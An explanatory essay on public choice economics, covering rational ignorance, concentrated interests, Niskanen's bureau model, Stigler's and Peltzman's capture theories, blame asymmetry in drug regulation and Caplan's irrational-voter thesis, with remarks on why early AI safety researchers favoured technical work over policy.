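# Public choice economics and rationalist scepticism toward government

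## What public choice economics says and who took it up

Public choice is the economic study of politics. It assumes that voters, legislators and agency heads pursue their own goals, as people do in markets. The field took shape between the late 1940s and the mid-1960s, and its best-known research centre has been at George Mason University in Fairfax, Virginia, since 1983. Robin Hanson, an economist there, ran the blog Overcoming Bias, and LessWrong, the main website of the rationalist community, grew out of it. Several early researchers on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence belonged to that community, and they mostly preferred technical research to politics. Public choice is one possible explanation for this preference. Others include libertarian leanings that predate the blogs and the possibility that these researchers were better at mathematics than at lobbying.

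The central principle of public choice is consistency, which Michael Munger calls behavioural symmetry in an introduction written for Econlib. An economist who assumes that a shopkeeper looks after his own interests must assume the same of a senator, unless there is evidence to the contrary. Munger adds that motives are mixed in both places. Some shoppers pay extra for fair-trade coffee, and some officials have real public purposes. But the rules differ. A consumer gets the car he chooses, while a voter gets whichever candidate the other voters preferred.

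Mid-twentieth-century economists had a developed theory of market failure, which covers cases such as pollution where private trade leaves people worse off than they could be. James Buchanan, who won the 1986 Nobel prize in economics for his part in founding public choice, objected that they compared real markets with an idealised politics (Buchanan 2003, *Public Choice*). Suppose a factory fouls a river. The economist works out the tax that would make the owner pay for the damage and stops there, as if a legislature would enact exactly that tax and an agency would collect it. A public choice economist also asks who would set the rate, what they would gain by setting it too low, and who would lobby them. A government failure occurs when political incentives make public action worse than a feasible alternative. A wasteful programme is not necessarily a government failure, since it may still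 do better than the unregulated market.

Geoffrey Brennan and Buchanan defend the assumption of self-interest in *Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Analysis*, a chapter of their 1985 book *The Reason of Rules*, by comparing a constitution to a building contract. Someone who hires a builder normally picks one with a good reputation, but the lawyer still drafts the contract as though the builder were a rogue, because the contract is meant to protect the client in that case. In the same way, they argue, self-interest is a "useful fiction" for comparing rules, and they accept that it may be more cynical than the evidence warrants. So they did not mean it as a forecast of how a particular regulator will behave, and anyone who uses it that way needs separate evidence about the regulator.

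Three books set out most of the early argument. Downs's *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957) modelled citizens as voting for the party they expect to benefit them most. Buchanan and Gordon Tullock's *The Calculus of Consent* (1962) distinguished everyday politics from the choice of the rules that govern it. Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explained why small groups organise more easily than large ones.

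An example Tullock gave in 1959 shows why voting rules matter. Each farmer in a district wants his own road repaired at the expense of all the taxpayers. In a version with invented numbers, there are 100 farmers, and each repair costs $100 but is worth only $60 to the farmer who lives on that road. A majority of 51 farmers can still vote to repair their own roads for $5,100, or $51 per taxpayer. Each member of the majority gains $9, each of the other 49 loses $51, and the district as a whole is $2,040 poorer, even though nobody has been wicked or stupid. Buchanan and Tullock concluded that citizens should look for better voting rules, such as requiring larger majorities for some decisions.

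### Rational ignorance

Downs's most influential idea was rational ignorance, which means not informing oneself about politics because one vote almost never changes the result. In a passage that Cafe Hayek (2017) reprints, he describes the single vote as "lost in a sea of other votes". The reasoning fits in one line. Let p be the chance that one vote decides the election, D the difference in money that the better result would make to the voter, and c the cost of becoming informed. A self-interested voter studies the candidates only if

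p × D > c

If p is 1 in 10 million and D is $10,000, a large stake for most households, the product is a tenth of a cent, which is less than the value of one minute spent reading. To justify an evening of study that the voter values at $50, D would have to reach $500 million. Even a tenth of a cent overstates the expected benefit, because study helps only when it changes the person's vote.

The value of p here comes from Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), who in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference* used state-by-state forecasts from the week before the 2008 presidential election. They multiplied the chance that a voter's state would be necessary for an electoral college win by the chance that the state's vote would be tied in that case. This put p at about 1 in 10 million in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, and 1 in 60 million for the average American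 voter. For 2016, Gelman (2016) put it as high as 1 in a million in the best-placed states, which raises the value of the informed vote to one cent.

D is much more open to argument. In *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024), the philosopher Toby Ord gives a short proof that the chance of casting the deciding vote in a contested single-level election cannot be much lower than 1 divided by the number of voters. That chance shrinks as the electorate grows, but the total benefit of a better government grows with the number of citizens, so for a voter who cares about everyone the two effects roughly cancel. If the better candidate is worth $100 to each of 300 million people, the total benefit is $30 billion, and a 1 in 10 million chance of securing it is worth $3,000, which would justify a good deal of reading. Downs's conclusion therefore depends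 heavily on the assumption that voters count only their personal gains.

The same arithmetic implies that a selfish voter should not bother to vote, yet about half of Americans do. William Shughart, in Econlib's encyclopedia entry on public choice, treats high turnout as the unsolved puzzle. Steelman (2004), in *James Buchanan*, asked Buchanan about it, who suggested that people vote to express themselves or out of a sense of duty, and admitted that economists had no satisfactory answer. High turnout weakens the formula as an explanation of why people vote. It is less of a problem for the explanation of voters' ignorance, since a person can vote to support a side without having read its programme.

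How much harm the ignorance does is another matter. *Is Voter Competence Good for Voters* describes a defence of the electorate, itself traceable to Downs, on which voters use party labels, the statements of opinion leaders and their own economic fortunes to act as if they were informed. That seems plausible for taxes and pensions. It is less so for a new technology on which the parties have yet to take sides. (Bryan Caplan's objection, that voters' mistakes are systematic and so do not cancel out, is a separate theory.)

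### Concentrated benefits and diffuse costs

Olson explains who pays attention to policy when most voters do not. A tariff on a foodstuff that 1,000 growers produce and 100 million people eat might cost each consumer $1 a year, or $100 million in all, and bring each grower $80,000, or $80 million in all. The country would lose $20 million a year. A consumer who found out about the tariff would have a dollar at stake, which isn't worth the trouble of writing a letter. A grower would have good reason to pay for a lobbyist, attend hearings and remember how each legislator voted.

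The growers are also tempted to free ride by letting the others pay for the lobbyist. But there are only a thousand of them, they can see who has contributed, and each has a lot to lose. A hundred million consumers have none of these advantages. Shughart explains American farm subsidies and textile tariffs this way, and he adds that neither would pass if legislators voted on each separately. Members from farm states promise to vote for textile protection in return for textile-state members' votes for farm subsidies, and both measures get a majority.

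The visible transfer is only part of the loss. In 1967 Tullock pointed out that people spend real resources competing for political favours, which economists now call rent seeking. If growers and their rivals spend $30 million on lawyers and lobbyists fighting over the tariff, that money produces no food. The same logic suggests that an agency may come to serve the industry it oversees, because the industry deals with it more consistently than anyone else does. Economists call this regulatory capture.

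### Selfish, ignorant or badly coordinated

Critics of government often confuse three complaints: that officials are selfish, that they are ignorant, and that they are badly coordinated. Suppose a corroded bridge stays open until it collapses. The chief inspector may have known of the danger and kept quiet because she would have lost a promotion by closing the bridge. She may have cared a great deal about drivers' safety but had no measurements of the steel. Or the inspector, the highway department and the mayor may all have known of the danger and wanted the bridge closed, but none had the authority to close it alone and each waited for the others.

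These failures look the same from the riverbank but need different remedies. An engineer's report would have helped the ignorant inspector save the bridge, but it would have made no difference to the selfish one, who already knew what it would say. New rewards and penalties might have changed the selfish inspector's mind, but they would not have supplied the measurements of the steel that the ignorant one lacked. The deadlocked officials needed a rule about who decides.

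Public choice has most to offer on selfishness, or more exactly on incentives. Munger separates problems of information, incentives and the difficulty of bargaining, which popular versions of the theory tend to run together. Rational ignorance is a claim about voters, and it does not transfer to officials, because a regulator's decision often settles the matter. If she is ignorant, it must be for another reason. The knowledge may be hard to get, or the harm from her errors may fall on other people. To illustrate coordination problems, Munger borrows an example from David Hume in which a thousand neighbours fail to drain a meadow they own in common. They fail partly because each hopes the others will do the work, and partly because a plan for a thousand people is hard to agree on and carry out. The second problem would remain even if none of them were selfish.

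### George Mason and its bloggers

Buchanan built up a research centre at the University of Virginia, left in 1968 for an unhappy year at the University of California, Los Angeles, and then joined Tullock at Virginia Polytechnic Institute, where their Center for Study of Public Choice flourished in the 1970s. Boettke, Clark and Kroencke (2022), in *Academic Entrepreneurship in Sometimes Hostile Environments*, trace the centre's later move to George Mason University to a dispute with an economics department that was growing more mathematical and less sympathetic. In December 1981 Buchanan mentioned to Karen Vaughn, an economist at George Mason, that he might move the centre. She argued, among other things, that the young university had "no entrenched interest groups to oppose the public choice agenda". Buchanan signed a memorandum in May 1982, and the centre moved the following year.

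Vaughn remembered that there was room for seven new faculty members and that the department grew by 30 percent, whereas George Mason University's *The Calculus of Achievement* says the department doubled in size. Either way, a little-known university had acquired an established school of thought, and three years later it had a Nobel laureate.

Whether public choice had also acquired a political programme is disputed. Buchanan always insisted that the research was neutral and that anyone who looked at politics realistically would become more critical of it. But Boettke and colleagues quote him calling in 1973 for a "counter-intelligentsia" to argue against collectivism, and from 1984 to 1986 he was president of the Mont Pelerin Society, an international association of free-market scholars. This does not refute the models, but it makes their influence harder to trace, because a reader who came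 to distrust regulators after reading a George Mason economist may have absorbed the libertarianism without the theory.

Much of that reading took place on blogs. The Center for Study of Public Choice lists several by its faculty: Marginal Revolution by Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok, Bet On It by Caplan, Overcoming Bias by Hanson, and Cafe Hayek by Donald Boudreaux. These writers were not simply Buchanan's disciples. Caplan had studied at Berkeley and Princeton, and Buchanan said in 2004 that he did not know Caplan's work very well. According to George Mason University's *Robin D. Hanson*, Hanson took master's degrees in physics and philosophy and spent nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA before earning a doctorate in social science. He is known for work on prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, and for futarchy, his proposal that voters choose goals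 and betting markets choose the policies to achieve them.

Caplan's version of public choice is harsher than Buchanan's. Buchanan held that we cannot presume political remedies will work, but he also told Steelman that he would not call public spending at 40 percent of national output necessarily wrong. In *Public Choice*, a post on Bet On It, Caplan treats the textbook case for an intervention as an upper bound on how well it can go, and asks economists to predict a government's future performance from its past. Rationalists would call such a prediction a prior, meaning a person's degree of belief before looking at the evidence on a particular case. The method is hard to fault, but the prediction depends on which past examples an economist uses. The eradication of smallpox supports a more favourable prediction than the antitrust blunders Caplan cites.

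### The rationalists and the AI safety researchers

The rationalist community consists of the readers and writers who gathered around Overcoming Bias from 2006 and LessWrong from 2009. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on artificial intelligence, posted alongside Hanson on Overcoming Bias before founding LessWrong. The community was mainly interested in how to reason well, which included weighing evidence with probabilities, noticing one's own biases, and knowing when to trust experts. Government was a side topic, though it provided good examples of people reasoning badly.

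The AI safety community overlapped with the rationalist community but was never the same group. Its early members worried about what would happen if artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system at or above human level across most intellectual tasks, pursued goals that its makers did not intend. Yudkowsky had co-founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, well before either blog existed. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, and Hanson was a research associate there until it closed in 2024.

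These researchers had little money and few people, so they had to decide what to work on. They could do technical alignment work, which is research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, or policy work, which tries to reduce the risk through laws, regulators, treaties or advice to governments. The implications of public choice for that decision depend on which complaint about officials one believes. If officials are ignorant, telling them about the danger could be the most useful thing a researcher does. If they are badly coordinated, the case for working on treaties gets stronger. Only the claim that they are selfish counts directly against advising them, and even then Buchanan's remedy was to improve the rules of politics, which is a kind of policy work.

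## Two models of the self-interested regulator

Buchanan wanted better political rules, but choosing them requires some idea of what officials want and how they get it. Two American economists offered theories of this in 1971. William Niskanen, who had worked as a defence analyst, described an agency head who wants the largest budget the legislature will grant. George Stigler of the University of Chicago described regulation as a product that industries buy from politicians. Niskanen's theory predicts that agencies will provide more of their services than the public needs, while Stigler's predicts that regulators will serve industry instead of the public.

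### The budget-maximising bureau

Niskanen published a first version of the argument in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (1968), three years before the book. He listed what the head of a bureau might care about, including salary, perquisites, reputation, power and patronage, and claimed that all of it grows with the budget. He thought the same held for an official who cared little about money and wanted to make changes in the public interest. So the model doesn't strictly need selfish officials, since an inspector who believes in inspections would ask for just as large a budget.

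The 1971 book, *Bureaucracy and Representative Government*, assigns a total value and a total cost to each level of output Q. In the notation of Miller and Moe (1983), in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, these are

value to the legislature = aQ − bQ²

cost to the bureau = cQ + dQ²

Here a is roughly what the first unit is worth, and b sets how quickly further units lose value. The first unit costs about c, and d sets how quickly costs rise. Society does best when one more unit is worth exactly what it costs. An extra unit is worth a − 2bQ and costs c + 2dQ, so the efficient output is

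Q = (a − c) / 2(b + d)

The bureau chief wants something else. She asks for a budget equal to the full value of her output, and her only constraint is that the budget must cover the cost of what she has promised. She therefore keeps expanding until aQ − bQ² = cQ + dQ². Dividing both sides by Q gives a − bQ = c + dQ, and so

Q = (a − c) / (b + d)

which is exactly twice the efficient output.

Suppose a city's restaurant inspections have a = 100, b = 1, c = 60 and d = 0, all in dollars. The twenty-first inspection is worth $59 and costs $60, so an efficient city stops at 20. Those 20 are worth $1,600 and cost $1,200, for a net gain of $400. The bureau carries out 40, which are worth $2,400 and cost the same, so the city is no better off than with no inspections.

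In the second case, costs are low. The legislature's valuation peaks at Q = a/2b, or 50 inspections, and more output beyond that point would shrink the budget. If each inspection costs $40, the chief stops at 50, collects $2,500 and needs only $2,000. She can spend the other $500 on staff she doesn't need. In the first case, an auditor would find no waste, because the bureau does its excessive work at the lowest possible cost.

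### Dropping the assumptions

The result depends on three assumptions: the bureau is the only supplier, only the bureau knows its costs, and the legislature is passive. A passive legislature shows the bureau what it would pay for each level of output, then accepts any offer that is no worse than getting nothing. Niskanen credited Tullock with the insight that a bureau makes an all-or-nothing offer when it trades one total output for one total budget, such as offering the city either 40 inspections for $2,400 or none.

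The offer works only while costs stay hidden, because a council that knew the price of 20 inspections would order 20. The economist David Friedman explains in *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets* that, in this model, the bureau finds the largest output whose value still covers its cost and then exaggerates the cost of anything smaller.

The legislature can also do well without learning the true costs if it takes an active role. Suppose it insists on paying a flat price per inspection and announces how many it would buy at each price. If the true cost is $60, the bureau does best to quote $60 and sell 20 inspections, which is the efficient number. Quoting $80 would sell only 10 and shrink the budget to $800. The excess disappears, although the chief still wants the largest budget she can get. If the true cost is $40, she quotes $50, sells 25 inspections and wastes $250. The efficient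 number is then 30, so a budget-maximising bureau has made the government too small.

Miller and Moe found that the legislature does even better if it keeps its own valuation secret and makes the bureau first say how much it would deliver at any given price. Since the bureau's budget is price times quantity, its best reply to every price is to promise as much as it can afford, which reveals its true average cost. The legislature then uses that cost to order the efficient amount.

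Niskanen most wanted to attack the assumption of monopoly. In 1968 he suggested letting bureaus compete for each other's work, tying the pay of the top 5 percent of staff to smaller budgets for the same output, or contracting the work out to private firms. He complained that reformers who merged overlapping agencies were removing the competition that kept their costs down. But contracting out doesn't help much if there is only one contractor. Under the flat-price rule, a profit-seeking monopolist would charge $80 and sell 10 inspections, half the efficient number.

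| Arrangement | Inspections at a true cost of $60 | Legislature's net gain | Inspections at a true cost of $40 | Legislature's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient output, paid for at cost | 20 | $400 | 30 | $900 |
| Niskanen's all-or-nothing offer | 40 | $0 | 50 | $0 |
| Flat price, legislature reveals its demand | 20 | $400 | 25 | $625 |
| Flat price, legislature hides its demand | 20 | $400 | 30 | $900 |
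| Single private contractor, flat price, demand revealed | 10 | $100 | 15 | $225 |

Niskanen defended the assumption of a passive legislature by arguing that legislators leave each agency to a committee, and that the members who join a farm committee, for example, want more farm spending than the chamber as a whole. In his account, the committee then presents its colleagues with the take-it-or-leave-it choice. An appraisal of his work in The Monkey Cage (2013) notes that he began with passive sponsors and later let them follow their own interests. Miller and Moe reply that studies of budgeting found appropriations committees to be rather frugal, and that if committees are the problem then the legislature deserves the blame. They seem right about that. Their own remedy of a flat price also has limits, because it requires something to count, and a committee that can price an aircraft would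 struggle to define a unit of drug safety.

### Do officials want bigger budgets?

Conybeare (1984), in *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition*, looked for evidence of budget-maximising in estimates of how public spending responds to its price. A budget-maximiser should never produce so much that further output would reduce its budget, so the elasticity (the percentage change in output divided by the percentage change in the budget per unit) should be at least one. A survey he cites gathered 19 such estimates from three studies, and only 6 exceeded one.

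The result implies that most of these bureaus produced more than the amount that would have maximised their budgets, which is odder than a plain refutation. Conybeare attributes this to the bureaus' weak bargaining power and to pressure from their sponsors to do more. The evidence also came mostly from local government, where a council can watch its agencies more closely than Congress can watch the Pentagon.

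A more direct test is to ask officials what they want. Julie Dolan used research from 1996 to compare the spending preferences of senior US federal executives with those of the public on 15 programmes. According to Government Executive (2002), the executives wanted more spending than the public on only two, the environment and foreign aid. On Social Security, 47 percent of the public wanted an increase, compared with fewer than 10 percent of the executives. Dolan found the same frugality on issues handled by the executives' own departments. Survey answers don't commit officials to anything, and an official who thinks the government spends too much may still fight for her own agency at budget time. Even so, Niskanen's theory gives no reason to expect officials to want less spending than taxpayers do.

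The broadest collection of tests is *The Budget-maximizing bureaucrat*, edited by Blais and Dion (1991), whose contributors studied budget requests, careers, voting and public-sector unions in several countries, with mixed results. Officials usually do ask for more money than they have. But Robert Young, in his chapter on careers, found only a weak link between the growth of an agency's budget and the advancement of the people who run it, which removes much of their motive for seeking a larger one. Later work has not vindicated the stronger claim that officials maximize their budgets. In *Altruism, accountability, and transparency*, Burke (2006) judged that most tests had shown the model's "limited validity", and he argued that many American state agency heads are not simply self-interested.

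Niskanen also revised his model. By 1975, according to reading notes on adambrown.info, he had replaced the total budget with the discretionary budget, the money left over once the agency has paid for its output. In *Пересмотр*, the Russian text of a later reassessment, Niskanen (1996) calls the framework of his book plainly incomplete. A chief who wants the largest surplus, and who can still make an all-or-nothing offer, will supply the efficient 20 inspections but charge the city $1,600 for work that costs $1,200. The famous prediction of a bureau twice the proper size depends on the assumption Niskanen abandoned, that the chief wants the largest total budget.

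The model also does not explain why governments grew. Tyler Cowen raised this problem against his own school at George Mason in *Why Does Freedom Wax and Wane?* (2000), which takes up Tullock's paradox that most Western governments typically spent no more than 5 percent of national output until about the 1930s, and then grew to 40 or 50 percent. An essay published by the Cato Institute credits Niskanen with insight into this growth, but officials presumably wanted money in 1880 too, and a constant motive cannot explain a sudden change unless something else also changed.

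### Regulation as a purchase

In the early 1960s, Stigler and Claire Friedland studied electricity regulation and found that it had little effect on prices. Stigler told colleagues that regulation was bound to be mostly ineffective. According to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, he gradually dropped this view as evidence accumulated. He then needed a theory to explain who wanted regulation's effects.

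Stigler (1971) argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that an industry generally acquires its regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Unlike private firms, governments can coerce, and an industry may use that power to get subsidies, keep out new rivals, weaken substitute products or fix prices. In return, the industry can supply the votes and resources that a political party needs. Stigler used the logic of concentrated benefits to explain why the public doesn't outbid the industry.

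His most interesting prediction is that industries will often prefer protective rules to cash subsidies. American quotas on imported oil raised consumers' bills by about $5 billion a year, and he estimated that the industry would have found $2.5 billion in cash just as attractive. But new firms would have entered the industry to share a cash subsidy, whereas the quotas went to existing refiners. Regulation could also benefit existing airlines by keeping out competitors. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk line since its creation in 1938.

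Stigler tested the theory on the truck weight limits that American states set in the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to trucks. He used three variables to explain why some states allowed heavier trucks than others. The first was the number of trucks per 1,000 people in the farm population, since farmers wanted heavy trucks. The second was the average length of a railway haul, since trucks threatened the railways mainly on short trips. The third was the share of highways with a high-quality surface. All three were statistically significant and had effects in the direction he expected.

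This supports the theory, but less strongly than it first appears to. Good roads can bear heavier trucks, so a public-spirited highway engineer would also use the third variable. The railway variable is stronger evidence, because the length of a rail haul has no obvious bearing on how much weight a road can take. Texas and Louisiana provide more direct evidence. They set a 7,000-pound payload limit for trucks that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the trains, and a 14,000-pound limit for trucks that served only one and so did not compete.

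The licensing data fit Stigler's theory less well. For each of several occupations, he tried to explain the year in which a state first regulated entry, using the occupation's share of the workforce and the fraction of its members living in large cities. He expected larger and more urban occupations to be licensed sooner. More than half of the coefficients were not significant, and he wrote that the results were "not robust". When he combined the occupations, he found a clear effect for urban concentration (a t-statistic of 4.00) but not for size (0.59). Poor data may partly explain these results, since he used 1930 figures for barbers although 14 states already licensed them by 1910. He also found that members of licensed occupations had higher incomes and less often worked for businesses with a reason to oppose licensing, but the higher incomes might be a result of licensing as well as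 a cause of it.

ProMarket, a publication of the Stigler Center at the University of Chicago, calls Stigler's regressions the most basic kind, with no robustness checks. Stigler himself claimed only a "modicum" of support from his comparison between occupations, which is limited evidence for a theory of all regulation.

### Peltzman's regulator has two audiences

Taken literally, Stigler's theory implies that a regulated industry should get the price a monopolist would charge. In *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976), his Chicago colleague Sam Peltzman explained why it usually won't. In Peltzman's model, the regulator wants political support. Higher profits win support from the industry but higher prices lose support among voters, so the regulator sets the price at the point where a further small increase would lose as much support as it gained.

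Suppose a product costs $10 to make and consumers buy 30 − p units at price p. Profit is (p − 10)(30 − p), which is zero at a price of $10 and peaks at $100 when the price is $20. Suppose also that each $1 rise in price loses the regulator as much support among voters as $8 of extra profit gains her from the industry. Raising the price from $15 to $16 adds $9 of profit, so she allows it. Raising it from $16 to $17 adds only $7, so she refuses and the price stays at $16.

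She would stop short of $20 even if voters gave the price very little attention. Near the monopoly price, another increase adds almost nothing to profit (going from $19 to $20 adds only $1 here), so a small cut pleases voters at almost no cost to the industry. The same reasoning suggests which industries will be regulated. A competitive trade such as trucking has much to gain from a higher price, and the customers of a natural monopoly such as an electricity network have much to gain from a lower one. Regulation makes less difference in an industry whose price is already between the competitive and monopoly levels.

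Peltzman's version is more believable than Stigler's but harder to refute. Unless somebody has measured the strength of the two groups beforehand, a rule that favours either industry or consumers fits the model. The model soon faced a hard test when Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978 and opened trucking to new competitors in 1980, against the wishes of the established truckers and their union. Trucking is especially hard for the Chicago economists to explain, because it was one of Stigler's examples and the truckers still had a lot to lose.

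### Blame for what people can see

Budgets and industry support are rewards, but officials also fear blame. If an official approves a dangerous drug, its victims can be identified, and a congressional committee will want to know who was responsible. If she delays a good drug, some patients die of a disease they already had, and their families may never learn that a treatment was awaiting approval. Lucas and Tasić (2015), in *Behavioral Public Choice and the Law*, point out that the costs and benefits of an official's decisions fall largely on other people. Blame is one of the few ways she bears the costs, and she is blamed mainly for visible harms, such as those from a dangerous drug she approved.

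In a hypothetical example, a heart drug has a 90 percent chance of being safe and saving 1,000 lives in the next year, and a 10 percent chance of having a hidden defect that would kill 2,000 people. Approving it now would, on average, save 900 lives and cause 200 deaths. But if the official gets full blame for deaths the drug causes and only a tenth of the blame for deaths it could have prevented, the 900 lives count as only 90 in her decision, against 200 deaths, and she orders another year of trials. Officials at an agency that licensed AI systems would have the same incentive to delay.

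Peltzman supplied some early evidence in a 1973 study of a 1962 law, passed after the thalidomide disaster, that required American drug makers to prove their products worked. He estimated that the law cut the number of new drugs by more than half. Critics answered that the number had begun to fall before the law passed. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat compared the usual statistical threshold for approval with one that would minimise the total harm from approving bad drugs and rejecting good ones. They found the usual threshold far too strict for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few treatments, but somewhat too lenient for prostate cancer. If officials cared only about avoiding blame for bad drugs, we would expect the threshold to be too strict for both.

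Deaths from delay can also become visible. AIDS activists drew attention to them by surrounding the headquarters of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 1988, and the agency widened access to experimental treatments. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to fund the agency's reviews, and it has worked to deadlines. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs, apparently because blame for delay had led the agency to approve some too quickly.

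Blame asymmetry and capture predict different mistakes, though they are easy to confuse because a sceptic about government can believe in both. A blame-averse regulator is too strict with new products, while a captured one is too lenient with the firms she oversees. The predictions coincide only where established firms want slow approvals to keep rivals off the market. An observer therefore can't tell from slow approvals alone whether a regulator fears blame or has been captured.

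### Reputation, public service and the proof of capture

Carpenter gives a different account of FDA officials' motives. In *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of the agency's regulation of drugs, he argues that they protect its standing with several audiences, including doctors, scientists, Congress, patients and the drug companies. A reputation for competence and for protecting the public gave the FDA power over a rich industry that had strong reasons to capture it. Concern for reputation also explains the agency's caution, since the reputational damage from approving a dangerous drug is hard to undo. The officials he describes are still self-interested in a sense, but one way they can gain is by serving the public well.

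The theory also makes the usual evidence of capture harder to interpret. In *Protection without Capture* (2004), Carpenter modelled a regulator who learns about firms as she reviews their products. Large, established companies can get quicker approvals because she knows more about them, even if she does not want to favour them. A critic who looked only at approval times would conclude that the big firms had captured her.

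Carpenter and the historian David Moss set out a stricter test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). To prove capture, a critic must first give a defensible account of what the public interest required. The critic must then show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest, and that the industry acted deliberately and effectively enough to have plausibly caused the shift. The weight limits in Texas and Louisiana come close to meeting this test, because road safety gives no reason to count railway stations, but most of Stigler's licensing results do not. Carpenter and Moss concluded that capture is real but often partial, and that a weakly captured agency may still do more good than harm.

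Public service motivation is an idea that departs further from self-interest. James Perry and Lois Wise, in *The Motivational Bases of Public Service* (1990), proposed that some people take government jobs out of compassion, a sense of duty or an attraction to making policy. Much of the later research has relied on questionnaires, in which people tend to describe themselves generously. Experiments on honesty are harder to fake. Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang, in *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service* (2017), had university students in Bangalore roll dice in private and paid them according to the numbers they reported. Students whose reports were suspiciously high were more likely to want government jobs. Sebastian Barfort and colleagues, in *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service* (2019), ran a similar experiment in Denmark and found the reverse. A general theory of officials' characters,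 whether cynical or admiring, cannot easily explain both results.

### Which parts have held up

Niskanen's best idea was that an agency usually knows more about its costs than the people who fund it, and can use that knowledge against them. His claims that officials maximise total budgets, and that agencies therefore produce twice what they should, have not held up well.

Stigler's theory has held up better in a narrower form. ProMarket (2021) identifies its enduring parts as the use of public choice logic and the strong influence of industry on how regulation is carried out. The larger claim, that regulation as a rule exists for the industry's benefit, fits quotas and entry licences much better than, say, the removal of lead from petrol. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) finds the evidence of political distortion overwhelming, but rejects the conclusion that regulation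 is always worse than the problem it is meant to solve. Blame asymmetry seems sound as a tendency, though its strength depends on who can draw attention to the victims of delay.

Stigler thought it useless to preach to the Interstate Commerce Commission about its favours to the railways, and compared such criticism to scolding a grocery chain for selling groceries. He wrote that the way to get a different commission was to change its political support and stop rewarding commissioners for serving the carriers. His more fatalistic readers tend to miss this practical lesson, which, like Buchanan's better rules, calls for political work.

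## Bryan Caplan's theory of the irrational voter

Stigler blamed industries for bad regulation and Niskanen blamed agencies, but in both theories voters' only fault is inattention. Stigler even dismissed the idea that tariffs could last for decades because people were confused about them. In *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007), Caplan argued that people are confused about tariffs, that their mistakes mostly lean the same way, and that politicians win elections by acting on those mistakes. If he is right, more honest officials would not help much, because they would faithfully carry out the mistaken policies that the public wants.

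### Why random mistakes would do little harm

Caplan begins with the best defence of an ignorant electorate, which economists call the miracle of aggregation. If uninformed voters choose at random, they split almost evenly between two candidates, and the few informed voters decide the election.

Suppose a million people vote and only 1 percent of them know anything about the candidates. Those 10,000 favour the better candidate by 6,000 to 4,000, while the other 990,000 choose by tossing a coin. The coin-tossers won't split exactly evenly, but the standard deviation of the gap is only about 1,000, half the informed voters' margin of 2,000. The better candidate therefore wins about 98 percent of the time. With the same proportions, she would win only 58 percent of the time in a town of 10,000 voters and practically never lose in a country of 100 million.

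This result depends on uninformed voters being equally likely to choose either candidate. If they lean towards the worse candidate by just 51 to 49, they give him a margin of 19,800 votes, almost ten times the margin the informed voters can give his opponent. Even a lean of 50.1 to 49.9 roughly cancels the informed voters' margin.

Caplan accepts that crowds are sometimes very accurate. He cites a contest in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox, and their average was off by one pound. But psychologists have found many questions on which the average guess is badly wrong, so he asks whether economic policy is one of them.

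### Four biases

Caplan argues that the public makes four systematic mistakes about economics. One is anti-market bias, a tendency to underestimate the benefits of markets. People who have it see profits as a gift to the rich and rising prices as a sign of greed. Caplan asks why petrol prices ever fall if oil companies' greed sets them. The public also guesses that the typical business makes a profit of nearly 50 percent, which he calls a wild overestimate.

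Anti-foreign bias is a tendency to underestimate the gains from dealing with foreigners. Economists answer it with the principle of comparative advantage, which Caplan illustrates with an American who can make 10 cars or grow 5 bushels of wheat, and a Mexican who can make 1 car or grow 2 bushels. The American is better at both. But if one American moves from wheat to cars and three Mexicans move from cars to wheat, the world gains seven cars and a bushel of wheat. (Caplan gives the gain as two cars, which seems to be a slip.)

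A person with make-work bias judges prosperity by the number of jobs instead of the amount produced. In 1800, feeding the country took about 95 of every 100 Americans, and by the time Caplan wrote it took 3. Someone with this bias would have expected the change to cause mass unemployment, but the former farm workers and their descendants found other things to make. Pessimistic bias, the last of the four, is a tendency to think that economic problems are worse than they are and that conditions are declining.

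These are biases only if the economists are right, so Caplan has to show both that the public disagrees with economists and that the economists deserve to be believed.

### The 1996 survey

Caplan's main evidence is the Survey of Americans and Economists on the Economy, a joint project of the Washington Post, the Kaiser Family Foundation and Harvard University. In the summer of 1996, interviewers telephoned 1,510 members of the public and 250 economists and asked both groups the same questions. Caplan (2001) explains in *What Makes People Think like Economists?* that the economists all had doctorates, worked full-time as economists and specialised in domestic policy.

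One set of questions listed possible reasons "why the economy is not doing better than it is". Respondents rated each one a major reason (scored here as 2), a minor reason (1), or not a reason at all (0).

| Possible reason | Public's average | Economists' average |
|---|---|---|
| Business profits are too high | 1.27 | 0.17 |
| Companies are sending jobs overseas | 1.59 | 0.47 |
| There are too many immigrants | 1.22 | 0.20 |
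| Technology is displacing workers | 1.26 | 0.29 |
| The federal deficit is too big | 1.73 | 1.13 |
| The government regulates business too much | 1.22 | 1.00 |
| Education and job training are inadequate | 1.57 | 1.63 |

Another question asked whether oil companies' pursuit of profit or "the normal law of supply and demand" was more responsible for a recent rise in petrol prices. Caplan reports in *Straight Talk About Economic Literacy* that 89 percent of the economists chose supply and demand, while 74 percent of the public blamed the companies. According to Econlib, the two groups differed systematically on 33 of the survey's 37 questions.

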